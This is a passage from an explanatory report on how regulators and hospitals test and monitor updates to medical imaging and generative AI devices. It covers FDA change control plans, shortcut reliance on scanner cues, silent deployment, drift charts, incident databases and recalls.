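That exception makes sense for something like a corrupted image file. But a company eager to release an update could look for an outside cause after every failure, so the plan should specify how many retests it allows and on which cases. The FDA's appendix covers the related problem of reusing test data, which lets developers gradually learn what is in the test set. It also includes a question about whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

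Plans can cover versions adapted to one hospital, which the FDA calls local adaptations. The manufacturer has to describe the local conditions that justify a separate version, and the labelling should reflect site-specific changes. The FDA is also willing to consider updates that software installs automatically, and suggests setting boundaries on them. The reliance test would then have to run automatically too, and block the release of any update that failed it.

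Local versions are hard to test for shortcuts. The FDA's general advice is to take test data from several sites that did not supply the training data. This is a good way to expose a marker that predicts disease at only one hospital, but it doesn't measure how well a local version works where it will be used. Testing only at that hospital can miss the shortcut, because the test images contain it too. A local version needs both tests, and a fall in accuracy at other hospitals is not by itself a reason to reject it.

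### A sample entry for a chest X-ray device

The entry below is an illustration, not a regulator's requirement. It is for a hypothetical device that flags possible pneumonia, with a plan to retrain it every year.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the whole network once a year on new images from hospitals that already use the device. Its purpose, image type and threshold stay the same. |
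| Cues | The printed labels "ICU" and "PORTABLE". Before each retraining, add any other printed marking whose frequency differs by at least 20 percentage points between patients with and without pneumonia. |
| Reference set | 2,000 X-rays without pneumonia or printed labels, from five hospitals that supplied no training images. Two radiologists confirm the diagnoses without seeing the device's output. The developers have no access to the set. |
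| Test | Paste each label into one copy of every image and a blank patch of the same size into another. Run the new version, the current version and the first authorised version. |
| Limit | For each label, count the images that it turns from negative to positive. The upper end of the 95% interval for the increase must be below 2 percentage points, compared with the current version and with the first. |
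| Performance | The new version must also meet the plan's limits on sensitivity and specificity for every scanner model. |
| Action on failure | Keep the current version and record the failure. The manufacturer may make one repair, by erasing printed labels from the training images and retraining. It tests the result on a second, unused set of 2,000 images. If that fails, it abandons the update or submits a new application. |
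| After release | Save every version and its outputs on the reference set, so that hospitals can return to the previous version. |

Suppose pasting in "ICU" turns 70 images positive only in the new version and 40 only in the first version. The increase is 30 out of 2,000 images, or 1.5 percentage points, and the paired calculation used earlier for 400 images gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.5 points. The update fails because the data don't rule out an increase above 2 points, even though the measured increase is smaller.

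The set is large so that harmless updates seldom fail. If two versions respond differently on 5% of the images but neither relies on the label more than the other, the new one has about a 98% chance of passing. Two labels and two earlier versions require four comparisons, and the chance of passing all four is still above 90%. Allowing one repair raises the chance that a harmful update passes from 2.5% to at most 5%.

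The entry includes the repair method because erasing the labels would be a new training method, which could depart from the authorised protocol if the manufacturer thought of it only after the failure. The FDA's text doesn't settle whether testing a repaired model counts as a permissible retest, so a manufacturer would want to ask the agency before applying. The blank patch helps to explain a failure, but the failure still counts.

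This entry has two gaps that a full plan should fill. It tests only for false positives, so a second entry should erase the labels from images of patients with pneumonia. It also limits only the increase in reliance. If the first version already responded strongly to "ICU", later versions could do the same and still pass, so the manufacturer would also need an absolute limit.

### Plans outside the United States

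*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) is non-binding guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that tries to align their rules. Some countries don't accept PCCPs at all. The forum recommends the same three parts as the FDA, though it calls the protocol a "change plan". It says acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, clinically meaningful and suited to the risk. The limit in the sample entry could meet that description if the manufacturer derived it from the number of extra false alarms that hospitals can tolerate. Like the FDA, the forum doesn't mention shortcuts, but it recommends a mechanism to prevent the release of changes that fail, and continued monitoring of the cumulative effect of changes.

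The FDA generally expects a new application for revisions to a plan, whereas IMDRF notes that some countries may allow minor revisions without one. IMDRF also gives more attention than the FDA to combining global and local updates, and warns that some countries may not permit changes for a single hospital. Combining the two complicates testing, because if a global update replaces a version that one hospital had adapted, the relevant comparison for that hospital is with its adapted version, not the one used elsewhere.

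The FDA and the British and Canadian regulators jointly published five guiding principles for these plans in 2023, and the forum's five principles follow them closely. The principles are not law. Canada's 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices also describes how to include a PCCP in a licence application.

The EU's AI Act has a narrower provision, for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider specified a change in advance and documented it for the initial conformity assessment (the check that a product meets EU rules), the change doesn't count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Under the EU's medical device law, the body that certified a device may still have to approve a significant change. The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply these rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission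 proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check the date in force.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

A PCCP works best when the manufacturer decides when its model changes. If the device uses another company's foundation model, the supplier may decide instead. FDA raises this problem, among others, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use AI to generate text or other open-ended output. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

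The FDA's discussion paper rates risk on two scales, one for how independently the device acts and one for how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's detailed account, gives some of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is rated low and advising a patient how to adjust insulin is rated high, although both only provide information.

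Nobody can test every question that a user might type, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first test the device on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks covering up to ten areas such as clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies and performance in different patient groups. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from running the device on past patients' data, through "shadow deployment", where it runs in a clinic without affecting care, to a prospective study. The manufacturer would have to test the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it.

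None of the ten areas specifically covers shortcuts. The closest is robustness, which involves repeating a question, paraphrasing it or reordering the information. This is much like editing a marker in an X-ray.

After release, the manufacturer might periodically repeat the benchmark and compare the results with the pre-release thresholds. The Innolitics paper lists two other options: having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and monitoring for drift. The manufacturer would also rerun the benchmark on an updated device, and a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one way to arrange this in advance.

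Like any accuracy test, the benchmark could miss a new shortcut unless it includes cases in which only the cue changes. A foundation model may also have been trained on a public benchmark's questions, as the FDA acknowledges. A new model could then score higher without being any better for patients.

### Updates by the supplier

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect and evaluate a supplier's changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. For changes in general, the agency is considering oversight ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before release.

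One technical control, which Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024, is to run the same test every night. If a device always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference from the night before reveals a change. The answers of generative models often vary from run to run, so the manufacturer has to measure the normal variation first. A nightly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. To detect a change in what the model relies on, the test should include pairs of cases that differ only in a cue. The manufacturer can run these pairs through the supplier's ordinary interface, as Gurram and colleagues did with edited images.

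A nightly test detects a change only after the supplier has made it, when patients may already have been affected. A safer approach is a contract that keeps the device on a fixed version and gives the manufacturer time to test the next one. Without such a contract, a PCCP offers little protection, because the manufacturer can't hold back an update that fails its tests.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the supplier would give the agency confidential information about its foundation model. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the supplier's permission. It might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results by subgroup, and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that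 each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

Such a file could suggest which cues to test. For example, if most of a model's pneumonia images came from intensive care, the device maker would know to test for reliance on signs of intensive care. But suppliers may see little reason to take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful.

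### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after release. The comment period closed in October 2026. *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

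Innolitics argues for relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterwards. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers later versions and patients, and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies get devices authorised, so it has a commercial interest in a lighter application, but it is right that a test before release can't show what a supplier's next update will do.

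Groups representing healthcare providers are more concerned with who is responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for changes in what a model relies on, because a hospital may be the first to see the wrong answers but usually can't run the old and new versions side by side. According to MedTech Dive, the discussion paper also gives manufacturers the main responsibility for monitoring, with a possible role for clinicians, hospitals and insurers.

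The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and foundation model suppliers among other businesses, supports rating risk on two scales but wants objective criteria for rating a device on each. It also wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and prefers tests of specific clinical tasks to a general assessment of "competency". The request for criteria is fair. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't said how much testing it would expect at each level of risk, which makes it hard to judge how much uncertainty the exchange would allow.

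The exchange is easier to defend for failures that are hard to stage in advance, such as a long conversation that drifts into unsafe advice, but it is a poor choice for known shortcuts. Monitoring usually detects a shortcut only when the cue stops predicting the disease, and by then patients have received wrong results. The manufacturer can test for a shortcut before release, for example by pasting a label into 2,000 stored X-rays, without putting any patient at risk.

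## Watching an updated model in a hospital

A manufacturer can't test an update with every scanner, ward and patient group it will be used with, so the hospital needs its own checks. These can begin before the update affects any patient and should continue as long as the model is in use.

### From notice to release

The hospital first has to know that the model has changed. Since October 2024, British rules have required healthcare providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. According to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, the inventory must include the current version and the year of its installation. A year is too coarse to show whether a jump in positive results began with an update. The hospital should record the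 exact date of each update to the model and to its scanners' software.

Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, point out that preprocessing code, thresholds and data interfaces can alter the output a user sees, as can the model's parameters. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes to any of these in advance.

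The next step is to run the new version on the hospital's own reference set and compare its results with the old version's, case by case. The set should include images from every scanner in use and pairs of images that differ only in a suspected cue. Hospitals with few confirmed cases could share a set. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes such a check using PERFORMS, a test scheme for people who read mammograms in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). A shared set saves work but won't contain each hospital's own markers and scanner settings.

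Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, show why the comparison has to be case by case. They ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography model, on the same 117,709 screening examinations from Norway. The versions gave the highest risk score to 10.1% and 10.7% of the examinations. Of the 737 cancers detected by screening, 642 got the highest score from the old version and 689 from the new one. Of the 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, 90 got the highest score from the old version and 89 from the new one. But the new version gave a lower score to 24 of those 90 and the highest score to 23 others. The study doesn't explain these changes. All the images came from one make of machine, so the study couldn't have revealed whether either version relied on the make.

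The hospital can then run the new version silently, using it to process incoming scans while staff see only the old version's results. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as the first stage of adopting a new tool. Silent running can show how the new version performs on current patients and whether it works with the hospital's systems, but not how doctors will respond to its results.

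*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of Google's mammography model at 12 sites in London in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98 both on the older images and in the silent run, so tracking the AUC alone would not have revealed the high recall rates.

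If the silent run goes well, the hospital can release the new version at one site or on one scanner while the others keep the old version. Results from the others give some indication of what would have happened without the update. The hospital should decide beforehand which results will halt the release and who may order a return to the old version. The old version has to stay installed and licensed, with its threshold on record. Going back isn't always safe, because a scanner's software may have been updated in the meantime and the old threshold may no longer suit its images.

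### Two versions on two periods

If the share of scans flagged as positive rises from 10% to 17% after a hospital installs a model update, the cause could be the new version, a change in the patients or images, or both. To separate these explanations, the hospital can run both versions on scans from before and after the installation.

| | Earlier scans | Later scans |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 11% |
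| New version | 10% | 17% |

On the earlier scans, the versions flag the same share. A reference set made only of earlier scans could therefore have missed the problem, which is a reason to add recent cases regularly. On the later scans, the old version's rate rises by 1 point and the new version's by 7:

(17% − 10%) − (11% − 10%) = 6 percentage points

This suggests that the new version depends on something that changed between the periods and that the old version largely ignores.

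The hospital should check that the difference isn't due to chance. Say there are 2,000 scans from each period. The versions disagree on 80 of the earlier scans, with each version alone flagging 40. They disagree on 200 of the later ones, of which the new version alone flags 160. The paired formula used for the pasted marker gives standard errors of 0.45 and 0.69 points, so the standard error of the 6-point difference is

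√(0.45² + 0.69²) ≈ 0.83 points

and the 95% interval is about 4.4 to 7.6 points.

Other patterns point to other causes.

| What the hospital finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both versions flag more of the later scans, by a similar amount | The patients, the disease rate or the images changed in a way that affects both |
| The new version flags more scans in both periods, by a similar amount | The update made the model readier to flag, perhaps because of its threshold |
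| Only the new version's rate rises | The new version responds to something that changed |
| Only the old version's rate rises | The update removed a dependence, or the new version is missing a real increase in disease |

The new version may flag more patients because of a real medical change. During an outbreak of a mild form of pneumonia, a more sensitive version would correctly flag patients whom the old one missed. The hospital should therefore break down the extra positives by scanner, software release, department and date. If most of them come from one scanner, starting on the day of its software upgrade, the hospital should first suspect the way that scanner processes images.

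The next test is to change only that cue. The hospital or the scanner's manufacturer processes the same raw data with the old and new scanner software, and both versions of the model read both sets of images. If the change in processing alters many of the new version's answers but few of the old version's, the update has made the model rely more on the processing. If the cue is a printed label, the tester erases it from images or pastes it onto them instead. If the breakdown doesn't point to any cue, radiologists who can't see the model's output can diagnose a random sample of the 160 scans that only the new version flagged, to check whether the extra positives are mostly false alarms.

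All of this requires a working copy of the old version, because its saved outputs cover only the earlier scans and its rate on the later ones is also needed.

### A scanner upgrade that tripled the recall rate

In one well-documented case, a commercial AI tool would have recalled far more women for further tests after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, although the tool itself had not changed. The Royal College of Radiologists uses the case to warn hospitals about such upgrades. The images came from a Scottish breast screening service, where four machines moved from version 1.7 to version 1.8 on different dates. The tool would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month with the old software, and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new. The first human reader's monthly rate stayed below 8% throughout.

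Each machine's recall rate jumped when its own software changed, so a change in the patients is an unlikely explanation. The tool's manufacturer responded by setting a threshold of 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new. With these thresholds, the tool would have recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The tool read stored images, so the extra recalls didn't affect any patients. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a recall rate of nearly 50% after the upgrade, but that figure comes from applying the manufacturer's original threshold to the whole three-year period.

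Setting a separate threshold for each software release lowers the recall rate, but the model remains just as sensitive to image processing, so the next upgrade may require another threshold. Upgrades are also frequent. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography examinations in which machines from one manufacturer, Hologic, ran at least nine software versions. Kelly and colleagues also found that Google's AI would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. This evidence is weaker than the Scottish case because the two machines were used to image different women.

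### Tracking the output without diagnoses

A hospital can count positive results every week without waiting for diagnoses. It should count them separately for each scanner, software release and site, because a jump on one machine can disappear in the total.

Counts from small groups are noisy. In the last four weeks of the London run, the model read about 1,400 cases a week. If the true recall rate were 5%, chance alone would move the weekly rate by up to about 1.1 points either way in 95% of weeks. For a scanner with a tenth of the cases, the range would be about 3.6 points either way. Kelly and colleagues saw large weekly swings in both the model's results and the readers', and warn that these swings make drift hard to detect.

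A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can detect a small but lasting change by adding up weekly deviations:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's rate − expected rate − allowance)

If the expected rate is 10%, the allowance is 1 point and the weekly rates are 12%, 13%, 12% and 13%, the running total is 1, 3, 4 and then 6. An alarm set at 5 would go off in the fourth week, while a rule that waits for a single week above 14% would miss the change. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to medical imaging. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, so the hospital would then compare the two model versions on data from the two periods.

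Software can also look for changes in the images themselves. Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system, still one of the larger tests on real data. Their drift test detected COVID-19 while the model's AUC hardly changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a more recent paper on chest X-rays, separates whether a change can be detected, whether it is relevant to the model's task, and whether it is harmful. It also discusses what action is justified when the signals disagree. A hospital that retrained its model after every detectable change would often do so unnecessarily, and each retraining could introduce a new shortcut.

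Another way to monitor without diagnoses is to run several models for the same task. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* mentions a group of models that monitors a brain-bleed detector in real time. If the monitoring models agree with one another but increasingly disagree with the detector, the detector should be checked. If all the models start to disagree with one another, the images have probably become unusual. Agreement among them all is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because models trained on similar data can share a shortcut. An old version that keeps running silently after the release can serve as one of the monitors.

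### Late diagnoses, and diagnoses influenced by the model

Sensitivity takes much longer to measure than the rate of positive results. In the part of their study that used stored images, Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. Doctors diagnosed 2,001 cancers, only 876 of them at the original screening. The model's sensitivity was 91.3% for those 876 and 54.1% for all 2,001. A hospital that judges an update after a few months would be using fewer than half of the eventual diagnoses, and these would be the cancers its own readers had found.

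Early diagnoses can also make the old version look better, even when the new one runs silently. In a group of 100 patients with a disease, for example, each version might detect 80, with 60 detected by both. Staff see only the old version's results, so they might confirm the disease in all 80 patients it flags but in only half of the other 20. The records would then contain 90 patients with the disease. The old version would seem to have detected 80 of the 90 (89%) and the new version 70 (78%), although each detected 80 of the original 100.

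After the release, the bias favors the new version, because doctors who follow its advice can make its shortcuts look correct. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) discusses a related feedback loop, in which a deployed model shapes the data used to train later models and so entrenches inequities. Kishore and Navaneethan found no measurements of this effect and no remedy in the studies they reviewed.

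The best protection is to have clinicians diagnose a random sample of cases without seeing either version's output. This gives an unbiased estimate of false alarms and may reveal unexpected patterns. When the disease is rare, though, the sample contains too few cases to measure missed disease well. In the London run, screening found cancer in 73 of 9,266 cases, so a random sample of 500 would contain about four cancers. To study missed disease, the hospital needs extra reviews of cases where the versions disagree, along with later pathology results and cancer registry records.

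Agreement with the radiologist's report is a faster but rougher measure. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of an AI tool whose disagreement rate with radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which would trigger a review of the affected cases. The College considers it unnecessary to fully check every diagnosis when tracking changes, as long as the method stays the same. But once radiologists can see the model's output, some will follow it, and disagreement may fall even as the model gets worse.

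### What hospitals manage in practice

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) cites the college's 2024 census, in which 69% of British radiology departments and 63% of cancer services were using AI tools. Of the radiology departments, 37% said AI had increased their workload and 56% said it had made no difference, so at most 7% saw a reduction. Every new tool also needs its own monitoring, usually by the same busy clinicians.

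These surveys measure use and workload, so they don't show how many hospitals compare versions of a model. The College's other findings suggest that few could do so thoroughly. Its members are concerned about updates that suppliers explain poorly or don't announce. Many hospitals also lack software that can extract findings from radiology reports, so staff have to audit fewer cases by hand. The College wants a single national monitoring system, and in September 2026 an expert commission recommended continuous monitoring of medical AI in use, as the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) reports.

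Limited access to a model can be a greater obstacle than limited staff time. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) discusses a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals could adjust its alert threshold but had little opportunity to fine-tune it. The model seems to have used doctors' orders for antimicrobial drugs as an input, so doctors may already have suspected sepsis when some of the alerts appeared. When COVID-19 arrived, alerts per patient rose substantially in a sample of 24 hospitals, and at least one large academic hospital switched the model off.

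A department with little time could start by logging the date of every update, counting the model's positive results for each scanner every month, and saving its output on a fixed set of a few hundred images. The department should also negotiate the right to keep the old version running for some months after each update. This burdens the supplier, so the hospital will probably get the right more easily before signing the contract.

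### Language models reached over a network

Many hospitals use language models that run on a vendor's computers. Kishore and Navaneethan warn that vendors may update these models without notice and that methods for monitoring them are immature. The Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance doesn't cover language models, so a radiology department that uses one needs its own monitoring procedure.

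The hospital can adapt the nightly test that Innolitics proposed to the FDA and run it less often. It needs to save the exact prompt, the settings, the date, the supplier's version name and the full output. Using invented cases means the hospital doesn't have to send patient data to the supplier repeatedly.

For example, a hospital might use a language model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. The hospital writes 300 letters and makes a copy of each that differs only in the name of the referring clinic. It also submits each original letter twice, to measure how often the model's answer changes when the text is identical.

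| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes when the clinic's name changes | 9 letters (3%) | 30 letters (10%) |
| Answer changes when the same letter is repeated | 6 letters (2%) | 6 letters (2%) |

Changing the clinic's name now alters the model's urgency ratings more often, but its ordinary variation hasn't grown, so the model has started to respond to the name. If both rates had risen to 10%, the model would only have become less consistent. Comparing only the overall share of urgent letters could miss the change, since some letters might move from routine to urgent while others move the opposite way.

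The supplier may withdraw the old version before the hospital notices the change. The hospital can then run the new version on old and new letters, but it has the old version's answers only for the old ones, so it can't complete the comparison of two versions on two periods. If the new version marks more of the recent letters as urgent, the hospital can't tell whether the old version would have done the same. It can still compare the versions on the paired letters, because the old version's answers to them are already on file.

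### Models that hospitals build or fine-tune themselves

Unlike a hospital that buys its model, one that fine-tunes its own can keep every version, examine the representations and training data, and return to an earlier version at any time. But the people who trained the model often test it too, on patients from the same hospital, so someone outside the development team should hold the reference set, and another hospital should test each version on its own patients.

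Hellmeier and colleagues propose alternating validation and fine-tuning throughout a model's life. A new round would begin on a fixed schedule, after an event such as an equipment change or a safety incident, or when monitoring detects a shift. For commercial devices, the manufacturer has to do the fine-tuning, because the hospital lacks the technical access and the change has regulatory consequences. The proposal deliberately doesn't require finding out why performance fell, so it can handle problems that nobody foresaw. But fine-tuning can restore accuracy by teaching the model a new local shortcut, so each round would also need to test what the model relies on.

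The rules for these models vary. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that a hospital in the European Union that makes or modifies medical software for its own use must meet the conditions in Article 5(5) of the medical device regulation. In the United States, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in 2026 that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. University of California Health, which runs six academic health centres, made a related request to the federal government in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). A regulatory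 sandbox lets developers try a product under supervision before they meet all the usual rules.

The case for a separate framework is reasonable, because requiring a new application for every local update would discourage hospitals from correcting a model that fits their patients badly, and a hospital can withdraw its own model within hours. But a model used at only one hospital is never tested on the patients and scanners elsewhere that would expose a local shortcut, and a small team may not have time to look for one. Lighter rules would be easier to defend if they required an outside test of each version, saved copies of earlier versions, and a test of whether the model relies on the hospital's own markers and scanners.

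## What regulators see after release

Suppose 20 hospitals use the same chest X-ray device, and an update makes it rely partly on a label that their scanners print. A scanner upgrade at one hospital later removes the label, and the device's sensitivity there falls from 85% to 65%. If each hospital sees 200 patients with the disease a year, the device will miss 70 cases a year there instead of 30. Across all 20 hospitals, missed cases rise from 600 to 640, and sensitivity falls only from 85% to 84%. Regulators have several ways to learn about faulty devices after release, but most would not reveal this failure.

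### Incident reports

US manufacturers must report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. They have 30 days to report, or five days if they need to act quickly to protect public health. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

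A missed diagnosis doesn't fit these categories well. A device with a sensitivity of 85% will miss 15 of every 100 patients with the disease even when it works as intended, so a doctor who finds one missed case has no reason to think the device is broken. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. Any one of those predictions could be reasonable. The fault shows only across the group, but incident reports describe one event at a time.

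Doctors also report few of the events they see. If one missed case in 50 led to a report, the manufacturer in the example would receive about 12 reports a year before the label disappeared and 13 afterwards.

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. A blood glucose app and a laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of the reports. They state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their table the four most-reported product types account for only 82%. Many reports lacked the basic facts needed to trace a fault to one site or date.

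| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Without locations, these fields could not show that the extra missed cases came from one hospital. The categories can also mislead. Two reports recorded deaths, but the device did not seem to be involved in either. One company reported a patient's injury after a false negative, then investigated and blamed the false negative on an analyst. *MADE* (2026), a dataset for training software to sort such reports, warns that some labels come from manufacturers, who may have an interest in how they describe a fault.

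The number of reports is a poor measure of risk because the database doesn't record how often hospitals use each device. A company with many reports may just be more diligent about reporting. One patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

Staff often don't know whether the AI was wrong. The patient-safety nonprofit ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In August 2026, ECRI extended its own voluntary reporting network to AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. That should bring in more reports, but in the example someone would still have to suspect the device before reporting it.

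### Recalls

Recalls usually happen after someone has found a fault, so regulators can't rely on them to find one. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after FDA authorisation. The study measured this time from authorisation, not from any update that introduced a fault, so it doesn't show how long the faults had existed.

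Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. They found no entry in either for 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 recalled ones. Searching by device and manufacturer name could have missed some entries, but *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also suggests that some devices are recalled without a reported adverse event. It found recalls for 5.8% of devices and reported adverse events for only 5.2%. Manufacturers probably learned of many faults through their own tests or from complaints that never reached a public database.

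Among the recalled devices, the most common type of problem was how people used the device (12 devices), followed by the software's operation (11) and its output (10). None of these categories distinguishes shortcuts from other causes of wrong output. In the example, routine retraining might even remove the reliance on the label by accident, and then no recall or safety notice would record that the reliance had existed.

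### Surveillance plans and periodic reports

Surveillance that tracks rates has a better chance of detecting a change in what a model relies on than surveillance that waits for incidents. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. The figure comes from a review of 692 devices and counts only those whose authorisation documents report a prospective surveillance study. Some of the other manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so there, but with so few studies reported, outsiders seldom know what a manufacturer is measuring.

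European rules require more. Under the EU's medical device regulation, adopted in 2017, every manufacturer must run a surveillance system suited to the device's risk. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days and write safety reports every year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for medium-risk ones. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks. Great Britain has had similar rules since June 2025.

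The duty to report trends is the most likely to expose the missing label, but only if the manufacturer breaks down its figures by hospital. Missed cases rose from 30 to 70 at one hospital, which is unlikely to be chance, but the total across all hospitals rose only from 600 to 640, which could easily be chance. The manufacturer would also need confirmed diagnoses from that hospital, which it may never receive.

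Once the EU AI Act's rules for medical devices apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. Organisations using these systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for cancer screening, because some missed cancers are found only years later.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is also testing oversight methods in its regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock. The first round included a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors AI tools across hospitals.

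### Registries and the ECRI contract

A registry collects data on every use of a device at participating hospitals, including those where nothing went wrong, so it supplies the total number of uses that incident databases lack. *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* (2019) cautions that neither registries nor incident reports give a complete or accurate picture of how devices perform, and suggests adding data from patients' electronic health records.

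The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry for imaging AI. It compares a model's output with the radiologist's report and collects details such as the scanner's manufacturer and the patient's age. In the example, it could show that disagreements had risen on one make of scanner. It would work less well if radiologists had begun to follow the device's answers.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment, until 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Medical Device Network reports that the agency especially wanted strategies for detecting, assessing and mitigating changes in performance over time. The FDA's own researchers are working on tools to detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and understand why its performance changes. Tools that explain the causes would matter most here, since regulators can't tell from a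 fall in sensitivity which cue the model relied on.

In late 2026 the FDA gave ECRI a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use, and ECRI (2026) announced it on 3 December. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had already described the work at a conference in November. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate devices over time, in the settings where clinicians use them. Schabacker didn't name any hospitals or give a timetable.

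*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a physician's blog post (Yesil, 2026), reports that ECRI would form an advisory group of hospitals, recruit members until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If that schedule holds, the first full results will not appear before 2028. Whether they could reveal a change in what a model relies on depends on decisions ECRI has not made public, especially whether hospitals will record the model's version and the scanner for each result. The hospitals that volunteer may also be the ones that already monitor their devices well.

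### Normal chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

All these channels depend on someone noticing errors, in most hospitals a radiologist who reads the same images as the AI. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses a proposal in which an AI would report the X-rays it classifies as normal, without a radiologist reading them, and pass the rest to people. The proposal is attractive because about 330,000 X-rays in the UK have been waiting more than 30 days for a report.

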